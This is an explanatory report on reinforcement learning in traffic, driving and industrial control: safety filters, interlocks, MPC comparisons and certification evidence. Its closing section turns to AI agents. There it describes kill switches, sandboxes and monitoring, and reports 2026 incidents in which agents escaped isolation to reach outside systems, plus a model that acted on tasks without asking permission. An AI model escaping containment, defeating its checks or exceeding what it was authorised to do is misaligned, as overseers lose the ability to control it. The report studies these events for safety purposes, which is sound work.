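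More recent work still has a risky early phase. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a real vehicle learned with the help of human takeovers. It behaved almost randomly for the first 10,000 steps, and people had to take over often, which would be dangerous on a busy street if any takeover came too late. By 80,000 steps it could finish its route alone.

### A hundred cars in Nashville traffic

Policies trained in simulation avoid that phase. The CIRCLES project, led by several American universities, used them against stop-and-go waves, the traffic jams that form without an accident or a closed lane. One driver brakes a little, the next brakes slightly harder, and farther back the cars come to a stop. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an earlier experiment on a circular track, in which a wave formed among human drivers within about 90 seconds. It disappeared soon after one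 car switched to automatic speed control, and came back when that car's driver took over again.

In November 2022 the project put 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of learned controller for the test. One chose the car's acceleration, and the other worked through adaptive cruise control, the factory system that holds a set speed and slows down for the car ahead. In the second design, the factory system presumably still decided how hard to brake, so the learned controller's role was supervisory.

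Both could use target speeds from a central server, which based them on traffic further ahead. The server's data were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes, in segments of 500 to 800 m. Stop-and-go waves typically travel backward at 15 to 20 km/h, so a wave could move a whole segment or more before it appeared in the server's data. The policy therefore also needed each car's measurements of the vehicle in front.

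Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the limits around the acceleration-based policy. The software replaced the policy's choice, a_π, as follows:

$$a=\begin{cases}-3 & \text{if } h\le 6\left[\left(1+\tfrac{4}{30}\right)v+1-v_{\text{lead}}\right]\\[4pt] 1.5 & \text{otherwise, if } h\ge\max(120,\ 6v)\\[2pt] a_\pi & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

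Here h is the gap to the car ahead in meters, v and v_lead are the two cars' speeds in meters per second, and a is the acceleration in meters per second squared. The first line makes the car brake when a collision is less than six seconds away, with the car's own speed slightly overstated for safety. If both cars are traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), braking starts at a gap of 30 m. If the car ahead is traveling at 20 m/s instead, braking starts at 90 m. The second line makes the car close gaps that have become too long. The software also kept the speed between 0 and 35 m/s.

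Lichtlé and colleagues write that the braking rule prevents collisions, but it does so only if the car ahead brakes moderately. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the one in front brakes hard at 8 m/s², it stops in 56 m. The car behind, limited to 3 m/s², needs 150 m, so its driver or a separate emergency brake would have to prevent the crash.

The gap-closing rule stops the policy from saving fuel in useless ways. The reward at each step was:

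$$r=-0.06\,\bar E-0.02\,a^2-0.6\,\mathbb{1}[h\text{ outside its limits}]-0.005\,\frac{h}{v}$$

Ē is the average energy use of the car and the 24 simulated human drivers behind it. The third term is a penalty of 0.6, applied whenever the gap is so short or so long that one of the rules above takes over. The last term discourages long gaps within those limits, though the team switched it off at very low speeds and short gaps. Without the last two terms, a car could score very well by stopping on the highway.

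### What did the highway data show?

In simulation, miles per gallon rose by more than 15% in traffic with many waves when one car in 25 used the policy, which corresponds to about 13% less fuel. The simulator replayed real recordings from I-24 for the car at the front and used a standard formula to drive the cars behind. The controlled cars left longer gaps, so fewer vehicles got through. When simulated drivers could change lanes, they filled the gaps, and the waves became harder to smooth.

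The real highway was a harder test because the 100 cars were expected to make up only 1 to 3% of the traffic. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a second-hand summary of the Berkeley researchers' account, reports energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. This figure is surprisingly close to the simulated result, given how few cars took part, and deserves some caution.

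The highway had an unusually good system for measuring traffic. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), which describes another use of RL on I-24, to set speed limits for human drivers, reports 276 cameras along 4.2 miles. Software turned the video into a path for each vehicle. The cameras did not measure fuel use, so any energy figure derived from them depends on a model of how much each vehicle burns. Traffic also differs from day to day, and nobody could rerun the same rush hour without the 100 cars. Comparing vehicles near a controlled car with vehicles further away helps, but the two groups may have been in different lanes or different parts of a wave.

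Any effect on the traffic as a whole is also hard to credit to RL, because the cars ran several kinds of controller. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that one of the 100 cars, using a conventional model-based controller, broke up a stop-and-go wave by itself. The test therefore supports the idea that a few well-controlled cars can calm the traffic around them, but it gives much less reason to think that the controller must be learned. The same doubt applied to Loon's balloons and Yokogawa's valves.

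The test was a supervised trial. The policies' task was easy compared with city driving, because a person steered and each policy mainly had to track one vehicle.

### When imitation isn't enough

A policy that drives a whole car usually starts by copying people, but small errors accumulate. If the car drifts half a meter from where a person would be, it is in a situation that recordings of human driving rarely contain, so its next action is likely to be worse. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran into this problem in *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), where 30 million examples were not enough for plain imitation. Waymo then added artificial examples of the car going wrong and penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and the resulting model drove a real car.

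Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, took the next step at Waymo by adding RL:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t R_t\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\bigl[\ln\pi(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

The first part is ordinary RL. The second, weighted by λ, is larger when the policy gives a high probability to what the human driver did in the recordings, D. Both parts guide the policy in familiar situations, but the reward mostly guides it in unfamiliar ones, where the recordings contain little to imitate.

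This division of labor allowed a simple reward, with separate penalties for being within a meter of another vehicle and within a meter of the edge of the road. Each penalty was 0.6 at 40 cm. The policy had to learn everything else about driving, including traffic lights, by imitation.

The training data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenarios. These are the results for policies trained on the most difficult tenth. A failure is any contact with another object or any departure from the road:

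| | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenarios | Failures in the full test set | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in a simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The combination cut failures in the hardest scenarios by 38% compared with the better imitation method. On the full test set, it did slightly worse than that method, though the difference was about as large as the variation between training runs. It also covered less distance, so it may have avoided some collisions by driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress recovered much of the distance with little loss of safety.

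All of these tests took place in simulation. A failure rate of 2.81% per ten seconds means one failure about every six minutes, which would be intolerable on a street. However, some failures resulted from a limitation of the simulator. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the policy did, so if the car slowed down more than the original driver had, a vehicle that would have braked in reality could hit it from behind. The team examined 40 failures for each method, and this kind of collision accounted for 15 with the combined method and 6 with imitation.

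The paper is good evidence that RL can help with rare situations. It does not establish how much RL there is in Waymo's robotaxis.

### Nvidia's model explains itself

Nvidia describes a more recent driving model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). The model looks at camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and plans a path for the next six seconds. Nearly all of its training is imitation, from 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. RL is the last stage of training. It rewards the quality of the explanation, as graded by another AI model, and a planned path that matches the explanation. It also rewards paths that are smooth, close to the human driver's and free of collisions.

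Nvidia added these rewards one at a time to a small version of the model:

| Rewards in the RL stage | Close encounters | Quality of explanation (0–5) | Match between explanation and path (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 6.9% | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Explanation | 5.8% | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Explanation and match | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.85 |
| Explanation, match and safety | 3.7% | 4.4 | 0.83 |

When the model was rewarded only for its explanations, they improved, but it followed them less. A passenger or engineer reading them would have trusted the car more despite having less reason to. The fall in close encounters came mostly from the safety reward. Nvidia calculated these figures from recorded drives, so they measure the paths the model planned, not what happened when a car followed them.

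Nvidia also tested versions of the model in 75 difficult simulated driving scenes. The 25% reduction in close encounters reported in the abstract is a fall from 4% to 3% of scenes, or from three scenes to about two, with margins of error of two to three percentage points. The comparison measures the benefit of writing explanations, not of RL.

The company says that a test vehicle handled complex city driving without human intervention. It doesn't give the distance or the number of drives, say whether the model in the car had been through the RL stage, or describe any separate check on the planned path. The road test result is therefore a company claim, unlike the measurements in the table.

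The same caution applies to any company that advertises RL, whether Tesla, Wayve or a Chinese manufacturer. The term could describe a policy that learned to drive mainly by trial and error in a simulator, or a brief final adjustment to a model trained to copy human drivers. Outsiders would need to know the failure rate with and without the RL stage, and what else on board can overrule the model, to judge how much RL matters.

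### Why RL has a supporting role

Crashes are too rare for RL to learn from directly. If a system crashes once every million kilometers, a fleet of 100 cars that each drive 200 km a day will average one crash every 50 days. Each crash gives RL only one bad reward, while imitation learning can use every second of ordinary driving. Developers can provide more frequent feedback by penalizing close calls, as Waymo did with its one-meter margins. In Waymo's tests, this worked better than penalizing only actual failures.

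Simulators can produce any number of crashes, but only with simulated road users. Waymo and Nvidia both replayed recorded traffic, which is realistic until the policy does something the original driver didn't, because the recorded road users don't yield or brake in response. A policy trained this way can't properly learn to negotiate a merge, which depends on how the other driver reacts.

A reward for good driving is hard to write. In Waymo's tests, a policy trained with RL alone swerved more, accelerated abruptly and covered only 71% of the distance, because its reward was based only on collisions and the edge of the road. Imitation learning can teach much of the driving behavior that such a reward omits.

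Explicit rules can cover some of the rest. Lu and colleagues mention planners with a rule-based fallback layer, which they say guarantees safety, and note that their own method could use one. Without needing any experience of crashes, such a layer can reject a path that would hit a predicted obstacle and choose a safer one, such as slowing down in the lane. But it can't guarantee safety, because it can't protect a pedestrian the sensors have missed.

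The evidence above does not show whether an RL-trained policy has ever caused a crash on a public road. An investigator could establish that a car failed to brake for a cyclist, and perhaps that the planner had chosen the wrong path. Tracing the error to RL would be much harder, because imitation learning and RL adjust the same neural network. The investigator would need to get a copy of the network from before the RL stage and run both versions on the recorded sensor data to see whether the earlier one would have braked.

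## Why is constrained deep reinforcement learning still rare in safety-critical industry?

Constrained deep RL, in which the policy is a deep neural network, is probably rare in safety-critical industry mainly because it seldom improves on model predictive control (MPC) by enough to justify the work of adapting and checking it at each site. RL's weak guarantees are a more common explanation but probably not the main one, since MPC can't guarantee that a real plant stays within its limits either, and many plants use it.

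### Nine challenges from 2019

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) listed nine problems that kept RL out of production. A follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), attributed RL's slow uptake mainly to the gap between tidy experiments and poorly defined real systems. The left column of the table below follows the summary of the list in *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), and the right column gives examples from the deployments in earlier sections.

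| Challenge | Experience since |
|---|---|
| Learning on the real system from few samples | Most teams trained in simulators or from logs |
| Delays in the system | Hand-written rules chose the number of chillers, because the policy looked only 15 minutes ahead |
| Many measurements and controls | BCOOLER evaluated about 100,000 of 10 million combinations |
| Constraints | Filters, backups and interlocks enforced many of the limits |
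| Hidden conditions and change over time | Loon modeled its uncertainty about the wind, but few trials lasted long enough to test for wear |
| Poorly specified or conflicting rewards | A simulated agent switched chillers on and off every five minutes |
| Fast computation | Rarely a problem |
| Learning from fixed logs | Early BCOOLER models ignored their own commands |
| Explaining the policy | Operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask if they could stop it |

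Engineers have found ways around most of these problems, at least for slow equipment with a good backup. None of these workarounds addresses the cost of each installation or the difficulty of proving that dangerous failures are rare.

### Asking for zero violations

Constrained training usually limits violations only on average, while plants need limits that always hold. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, show what can happen when engineers ask such an algorithm for no violations at all. They simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump, where the permitted temperature band narrows when the family is at home. The algorithm adjusted its penalty multiplier λ like this:

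$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\bigl(100,\ \max(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-d))\bigr)$$

Ĵ_c is the estimated total violation, d is the permitted total and η sets the size of each adjustment. With d at zero, λ could fall only if the estimated violation was negative, which makes no physical sense. Some violation was also unavoidable, because a run could start outside the band and the house had no cooling. The multiplier λ therefore climbed to its cap of 100 in all ten training runs. The team had chosen that cap, so the strict limit ended up acting as a hand-chosen penalty weight.

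Other methods come closer to what plants need. Bloor and colleagues describe several that tighten each limit by a margin based on the model's uncertainty, as BCOOLER's filter did. Su and colleagues count safety layers among the methods that can guarantee hard limits are met, but warn that the guarantee may fail on real equipment because of model errors.

The mismatch is therefore a good reason not to let an unprotected policy control a plant. It explains less well why industry rarely uses policies that have finished their risky learning in a simulator and whose actions pass through a safety filter.

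### MPC under strict limits

MPC also failed to keep the simulated house within its band, but it handled the strict limits better than RL. These are averages for two-week test periods outside summer. The RL rows use soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm:

| Controller | Energy use (kWh/m²) | Degree-hours outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, penalty weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
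| RL, penalty weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| MPC, strict limits | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| RL, constrained training | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| RL, penalty weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |

With a penalty weight of 2, RL and MPC used almost the same energy. With strict limits, RL used 22% more energy than MPC and still had more violations. Raising RL's penalty weight to 100 reduced its violations to slightly below MPC's, but it then used 35% more energy. This is a substantial argument for MPC in plants with strict limits.

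The comparison gave MPC some advantages. MPC received forecasts of the heat from people and appliances, and it estimated temperatures inside the walls and floor that the RL policy did not receive. Both had perfect weather forecasts. In the mildest test period, RL usually achieved the better trade-off between energy and comfort.

RL often appeals to engineers because it doesn't require them to build a model, but this policy needed far more data than MPC. Liebeskind and colleagues fitted the MPC model to two weeks of operation and checked it on two more. The RL policy trained for 1.2 million 15-minute steps, equivalent to 34 years of operation. This was possible only because the team had a fast, nearly exact copy of the simulated house. For a real plant, engineers would first have to build such a copy.

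RL computed each decision in 22 microseconds, while MPC took about four seconds. But that difference hardly matters when commands are many minutes apart, as they also were for Loon's balloons.

Other comparisons mostly show small differences. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a year-long simulation in which RL saved 7.1% of energy and three kinds of MPC saved 7.2 to 8.4%. They also cite a study in which RL beat a simple form of MPC when predictions were imperfect. Mulayim and colleagues cite tests in a commercial building, where a form of MPC saved over 50% and RL saved 48%.

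The case for RL is stronger where conventional planning works badly. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites comparisons on problems ranging from greenhouses to parking. In one of them, on drone racing, a learned policy beat optimal control on a real drone. The valves that Yokogawa's customer had failed to automate may be an industrial example. But a plant that already runs MPC successfully has little reason to replace it for a gain of one or two percent.

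### What do 2,000 clean hours prove?

Even a policy that outperforms MPC has to be safe, and a clean operating record is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Suppose a controller has the same probability p of failing in every hour, and each hour is independent of the others. The probability of no failures in n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

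$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the *rule of three*, if the true violation rate were higher than 3/n per hour, the chance of seeing no violations in n hours would be less than 5%. The 2,000 hours without a violation in the Chinese server rooms therefore show only that the rate was probably below 0.0015 per hour, or about one violation a month.

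Real hours aren't independent. A hundred hours of mild spring weather provide little evidence about a heat wave, so 2,000 consecutive hours usually provide less evidence than the formula implies.

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, sets much lower rates. It defines four safety integrity levels, and for functions that operate continuously, each level has a range of permitted dangerous failures per hour. The rule of three gives the clean operating time needed to show that a system meets the upper end of each range:

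| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean operation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | Below 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | Below 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Showing that a system fails less than once per million hours takes three million hours of operation without a failure. A thousand identical machines could log those hours in about four months, but a chemical plant is often one of a kind. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

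As in aviation, engineers use known hardware failure rates and check the software against a specification, in addition to counting operating time, to judge whether a system is safe. They can do the same for the computer that runs a neural network, but the network's millions of learned parameters have no such specification to check against.

### Leaving safety to the interlock

A learned controller doesn't need to reach any of these levels if an independent interlock performs the safety function. The same arrangement lets plants use MPC. Under IEC 61508, engineers must already allow for the failure of ordinary controllers, and they may not assume that a controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours unless it was designed to the standard.

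As with Auto GCAS, safety also depends on how often the controller causes an emergency. Suppose an interlock fails in one emergency out of 100. If the old controller caused an emergency every ten years and a learned controller causes one every year, the average time between accidents would fall from 1,000 years to 100.

A clean record of 2,000 hours can't rule this out, since it is consistent with up to 13 emergencies a year. But three clean years would be enough to show a rate below one a year. A good interlock can therefore shorten the trial a plant needs from centuries to a few years, which is long but possible.

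Lack of proof is therefore a strong explanation for RL's absence from safety functions and from machines that cannot stop safely. For a distillation column that can shut down safely, the bigger concern may be lost production, because a policy that keeps triggering the interlock is expensive even if nobody gets hurt.

### Paying for the same work at every site

In the Indiana trial, RL was estimated to save only three days of engineering out of nine compared with MPC, partly because either method needs about four days to install and test the equipment. Mulayim and colleagues point out that building an accurate simulator for every site would bring back the engineering work that RL was supposed to remove.

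Much of the remaining work has little to do with the algorithm. In the commercial-building tests that Mulayim and colleagues cite, controllers often failed because of communication errors between software systems, a problem that a better learning algorithm would not fix.

Equipment also changes over time. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of RL in systems that interact with people, says that major changes in the environment may force developers to redesign and redeploy the algorithm. In industry, this conflicts with the need to prove that a policy is safe. If engineers leave the policy unchanged, the plant may slowly drift away from the conditions in which the policy was safe, but if they retrain it, the hours without a violation belong to the old policy. BCOOLER's networks were retrained every day, so under a strict reading it never had more than 24 hours of evidence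 for the current version. A fixed interlock or filter helps because its own record carries over when the policy is updated.

Staff also need a reason to trust a policy whose decisions they can't follow. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies and identifies unpredictable outputs and the lack of an accepted way to qualify AI systems as recurring barriers. The interviews concerned language-model agents for software engineering, so they are only indirect evidence about plant control. A trained control policy can give the same command every time it sees the same readings, which removes one source of unpredictability, but it also lacks an accepted qualification process.

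Liability and regulation are plausible obstacles too, though there is little public evidence of how many projects they have stopped. If a learned policy damages a compressor, the plant's owner, the installer and the software supplier may all dispute who is responsible, and none can point to a faulty line of code. The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical infrastructure such as gas or electricity supply. There is a stronger argument that a controller falls outside that category if it only saves energy and sits behind an independent interlock. Companies therefore have legal as well as technical reasons to keep RL away from safety functions.

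### Certificates from a simulator

Jang and colleagues argue that RL rarely reaches production because operators have no principled way to decide whether a policy is safe to deploy. Their DEPLOY-RL procedure chooses between its three verdicts by predicting a policy's risk of failure, p̂, and adding a margin q, based on how badly it underestimated the risk for 500 other policies:

$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{deploy} & \text{if }\hat p+q\le 0.05\\ \text{do not deploy} & \text{if }\hat p>0.05\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

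With a margin of 0.01, a policy with a predicted risk of 0.02 passes, while a predicted risk of 0.045 leads to abstention.

The tests were all simulated, and Jang and colleagues call the guarantees "simulator-relative". The share of approved policies that were unsafe rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when the mix of conditions differed by 10% from the one specified in advance, and to 19.4% when it differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%, but a plant's operators would first have to notice that conditions had changed.

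The definition of "safe" is also too loose for a safety function. An approved policy may fail in up to 5% of the simulated runs, and 30% of the runs include unusual stress. A papermaking run lasts eight hours, so this allows about one failure every 160 hours. Most of these failures would probably be bad paper rather than accidents, because the limits concern the paper's weight and moisture. By the same test, 22.3% of deployments with PID and 18.7% with MPC were unsafe, although plants rely on both. The procedure may therefore help decide which policy deserves a supervised trial, but it can't replace an interlock.

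Explanations offer another kind of evidence. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained to run a factory's air compressors. In simulation, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. The team tested the policy in hand-made situations, such as rising demand at different air pressures, and found that pressure and the demand forecast affected its commands most, as an engineer would expect.

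These tests can reveal a policy that responds in the wrong direction, but they can't show that no dangerous situation remains. Bezold and colleagues call for more research on rare and adversarial conditions before anyone fully endorses such policies for safety-critical systems. Reading the reward function isn't enough either. The published formula penalizes pressure that is too high but not pressure that is too low, so taken literally it would favor switching every compressor off. Something else in the simulator presumably prevented this.

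### Unreported successes and failures

RL may be more common than it appears from the literature. Companies have little reason to describe a controller that gives them an advantage. Yokogawa now offers AI control as a standard function, and Bloor and colleagues mention lesser-known projects, including a policy that controlled acidity in an open tank of algae after learning to imitate a PID controller. Adoption is probably growing, but mostly in tasks that save energy or improve quality, while conventional systems remain responsible for safety.

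Companies have even less reason to publish failures, so a clean published record can be misleading. Suppose 40 plants each test a policy for 30 days, and the true failure rate is one per 1,000 hours. About 19 of the trials will have no failures. If only those plants publish, the literature will contain nearly 14,000 hours without a failure, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of about 0.0002 failures per hour, although the true rate is almost five times as high.

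Published savings can be misleading too. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) discusses a review of 80 papers on field tests of advanced climate control in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the researchers controlled only part of the building, and none of those 46 papers explicitly accounted for heat flowing in from neighboring rooms.

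In one simulated example, a controller lets one zone get cooler, which lowers the zone's heating cost over five days from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of 18%. But heat flows in from the rest of the building and raises heating costs there by $1.21, so the real saving is 62 cents, about 6% of the zone's original cost. If the zone had no outside walls, there would be no saving.

Gnu-RL's conference room and the NEST office were both single rooms in larger buildings, so the same correction may apply to them, in an amount that depends on how much the controller changed the room's temperature. Khabbazi and Kircher suggest that adoption of advanced climate control is low partly because of doubts about whether savings will last in real buildings. Inflated results probably make those doubts worse, since a building owner who pays for an 18% saving and gets 6% is unlikely to buy a second system.

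## What do these deployments suggest about constraining more general AI systems?

The deployments suggest that limits on a general AI system should be placed outside it, but they give little evidence that such limits would hold, because each controller could do only a few things to one kind of machine. The general systems discussed here are mostly AI *agents*, language models that use software tools to carry out tasks, for example by running programs or searching the web. Applying a chiller plant's record to agents is an analogy, and it needs support from evidence about agents themselves, some of which comes from the incidents of 2026.

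### The case for borrowing the safeguards

The H1 humanoid's walking policy often exceeded the robot's torque limits without a filter, but stayed within them with one. The Trane plants also had safeguards outside their policy. Software checked every command, the policy could adjust only 12 controls, the old control rules could take over, and staff supervised the trial. If these measures can constrain a controller that makes mistakes, they may also constrain a more general agent that nobody fully understands.

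OpenAI already uses a similar arrangement. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI conducts a safety review before moving a model from research to employee use, and another before releasing it to the public. During training, models run in *sandboxes* (isolated computing environments) without live internet access, while other software monitors them.

OpenAI also has something like an interlock, called Control Room. As Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs*, the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whenever a research job requests output. When Control Room receives an order to stop a job, the job loses access to output within 35 seconds. If Control Room goes down, every job loses access. The analogy with an interlock is fairly close, since the stop doesn't depend on the job's own code.

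### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for stronger evidence than a good operating record. It draws an analogy with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* predicts what the AI's actions will do, a *safety specification* defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

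BCOOLER had rough versions of all three components in the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, with ten neural networks as the world model, 83 limits as the safety specification and a filter as the verifier. But its networks would probably rank at level 1, a trained black-box simulator, on the proposal's scale from 0 to 5 for world models, and its filter proved nothing about the real plant. The Trane trials are therefore not evidence that guaranteed-safe AI works.

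A proof is also only as good as the world model. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The policy will then meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With an ε of one in a thousand, this comes to 99.7% for three steps but only 37% for 1,000. An agent on a long task would need a far more accurate model, since reaching 99.9% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of one in a million.

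One objection is that nobody can model the world that well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are right, though an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, an accurate world model must be possible. This is less convincing, because people might not be able to read the AI's own model, and an agent can do serious damage without understanding its surroundings well.

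Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas, hoping to make AI systems as dependably safe as nuclear power stations and airliners (ARIA, 2024). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says success would depend on showing that its "gatekeeper" AI works in a safety-critical domain, and gives energy networks as one possible use.

The program has since changed course. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann) reports that by May 2026, international agreement on using gatekeepers had become "less likely" and AI had advanced faster than expected. The program moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modeling and proof, and made cybersecurity its initial focus. It still aims to certify systems made up of a main controller, a monitor and a backup. The change postpones the kind of demonstration from which we would learn most about transfer, but it doesn't show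 that the original idea fails.

ARIA (2025) described a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as the leading candidate for a first demonstration. Ammann reports some evidence for this approach from an earlier DARPA program, in which verified software components withstood sustained simulated attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Like an interlock around a learned controller, a verified firewall around an agent would be useful because engineers can prove things about the small component without proving anything about the large one.

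### Safety cases

Instead of a proof, other proposals use a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and suggest them for the most capable AI systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, propose rethinking the foundations of such cases for AI.

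The arguments a developer can make for an AI system's safety depend on what the system can do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several, including that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe and that the controls on it are strong enough to prevent one. The inability argument nearly applies to Amazon's policy for rooftop air conditioners, because the policy can only recommend two thresholds for a damper. The developer of an agent with wide access to computers has to rely on other arguments, such as the strength of the controls on the agent.

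In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run for a frontier model. Its guidelines cover containment, monitoring and training against misbehavior, and recommend a system that can automatically pause a run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to RL training, not to deployment. According to Raj, by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job involving agents.

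OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. BCOOLER's networks changed every day, but each new version had the same 12 controls. A new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't, in which case some of the old evidence no longer applies.

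### What a cooling plant has that an agent lacks

A cooling plant has a short list of commands, so software could check any of BCOOLER's roughly 10 million combinations against the action constraints. No such list is possible for an agent that can write and run programs, because the single command "run this program" can do almost anything. Developers can remove tools until the list is short again, but people want agents largely because of those tools.

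The plant's limits are also measurable. Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers routinely write safety specifications for automated controllers, but that doing so is harder in open-ended settings, such as specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

"Stay within what the user authorized" is similarly hard to write as an inequality. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the commentary *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI could evidently measure this behavior well enough to hold back the model, but its tests sampled the model's behavior, whereas a filter in a plant checks each command before sending it.

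Slow dynamics also make these systems easier to constrain. Water takes minutes to warm up, while a more general AI agent can take many actions in a minute, and many copies of it can work at once.

An AI agent most resembles a cooling plant in having a safe state, since stopping it is usually safe, as idling was for the InnoCube satellite. But stopping an agent doesn't undo a message it has already sent, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a job's other software may keep running after Control Room cuts off the model's output. Stopping an agent halfway through reorganizing a database could also leave the database unusable.

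The most important difference between BCOOLER and a more general AI agent is that BCOOLER could not change the building management system that checked its commands. A general agent that works with software might be able to change the checks on it, because they are software too.

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past restrictions meant to isolate them from the internet and gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. CIOL reports that they exploited weaknesses in shared research infrastructure. The incident is direct evidence that agents can act on the system meant to contain them. The agents were operating under reduced safeguards, so we can infer little about how often agents in ordinary use would do the same.

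OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring, and held back a larger RL run until August 28.

Containment failed again on September 20, when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, but this time the monitoring worked. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

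OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. That would have given people plenty of time to intervene, so fast dynamics may be less of an obstacle than they seem. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident and knew what it had to catch, and recorded agents can't react to being monitored. The September alert is better evidence because it happened live, though it is only one case.

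Both incidents support using several layers of protection if the layers fail independently. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard calculation that if two safeguards each fail one time in 100, independently, both fail together one time in 10,000. If one weakness in shared infrastructure lets an agent past both, the figure could be close to one in 100. Auto GCAS had a similar problem with shared sensors, but an agent, unlike a faulty sensor, may look for ways to defeat the second safeguard.

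### Incomplete rules and unreliable measurements

Two lessons have the most support because evidence for them comes from both plants and agents. One is that rules are incomplete when experts first write them down, as the Trane team found with its facility managers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same problem with a model trained for long tasks, which failed during limited internal use in ways that the tests before deployment had not covered.

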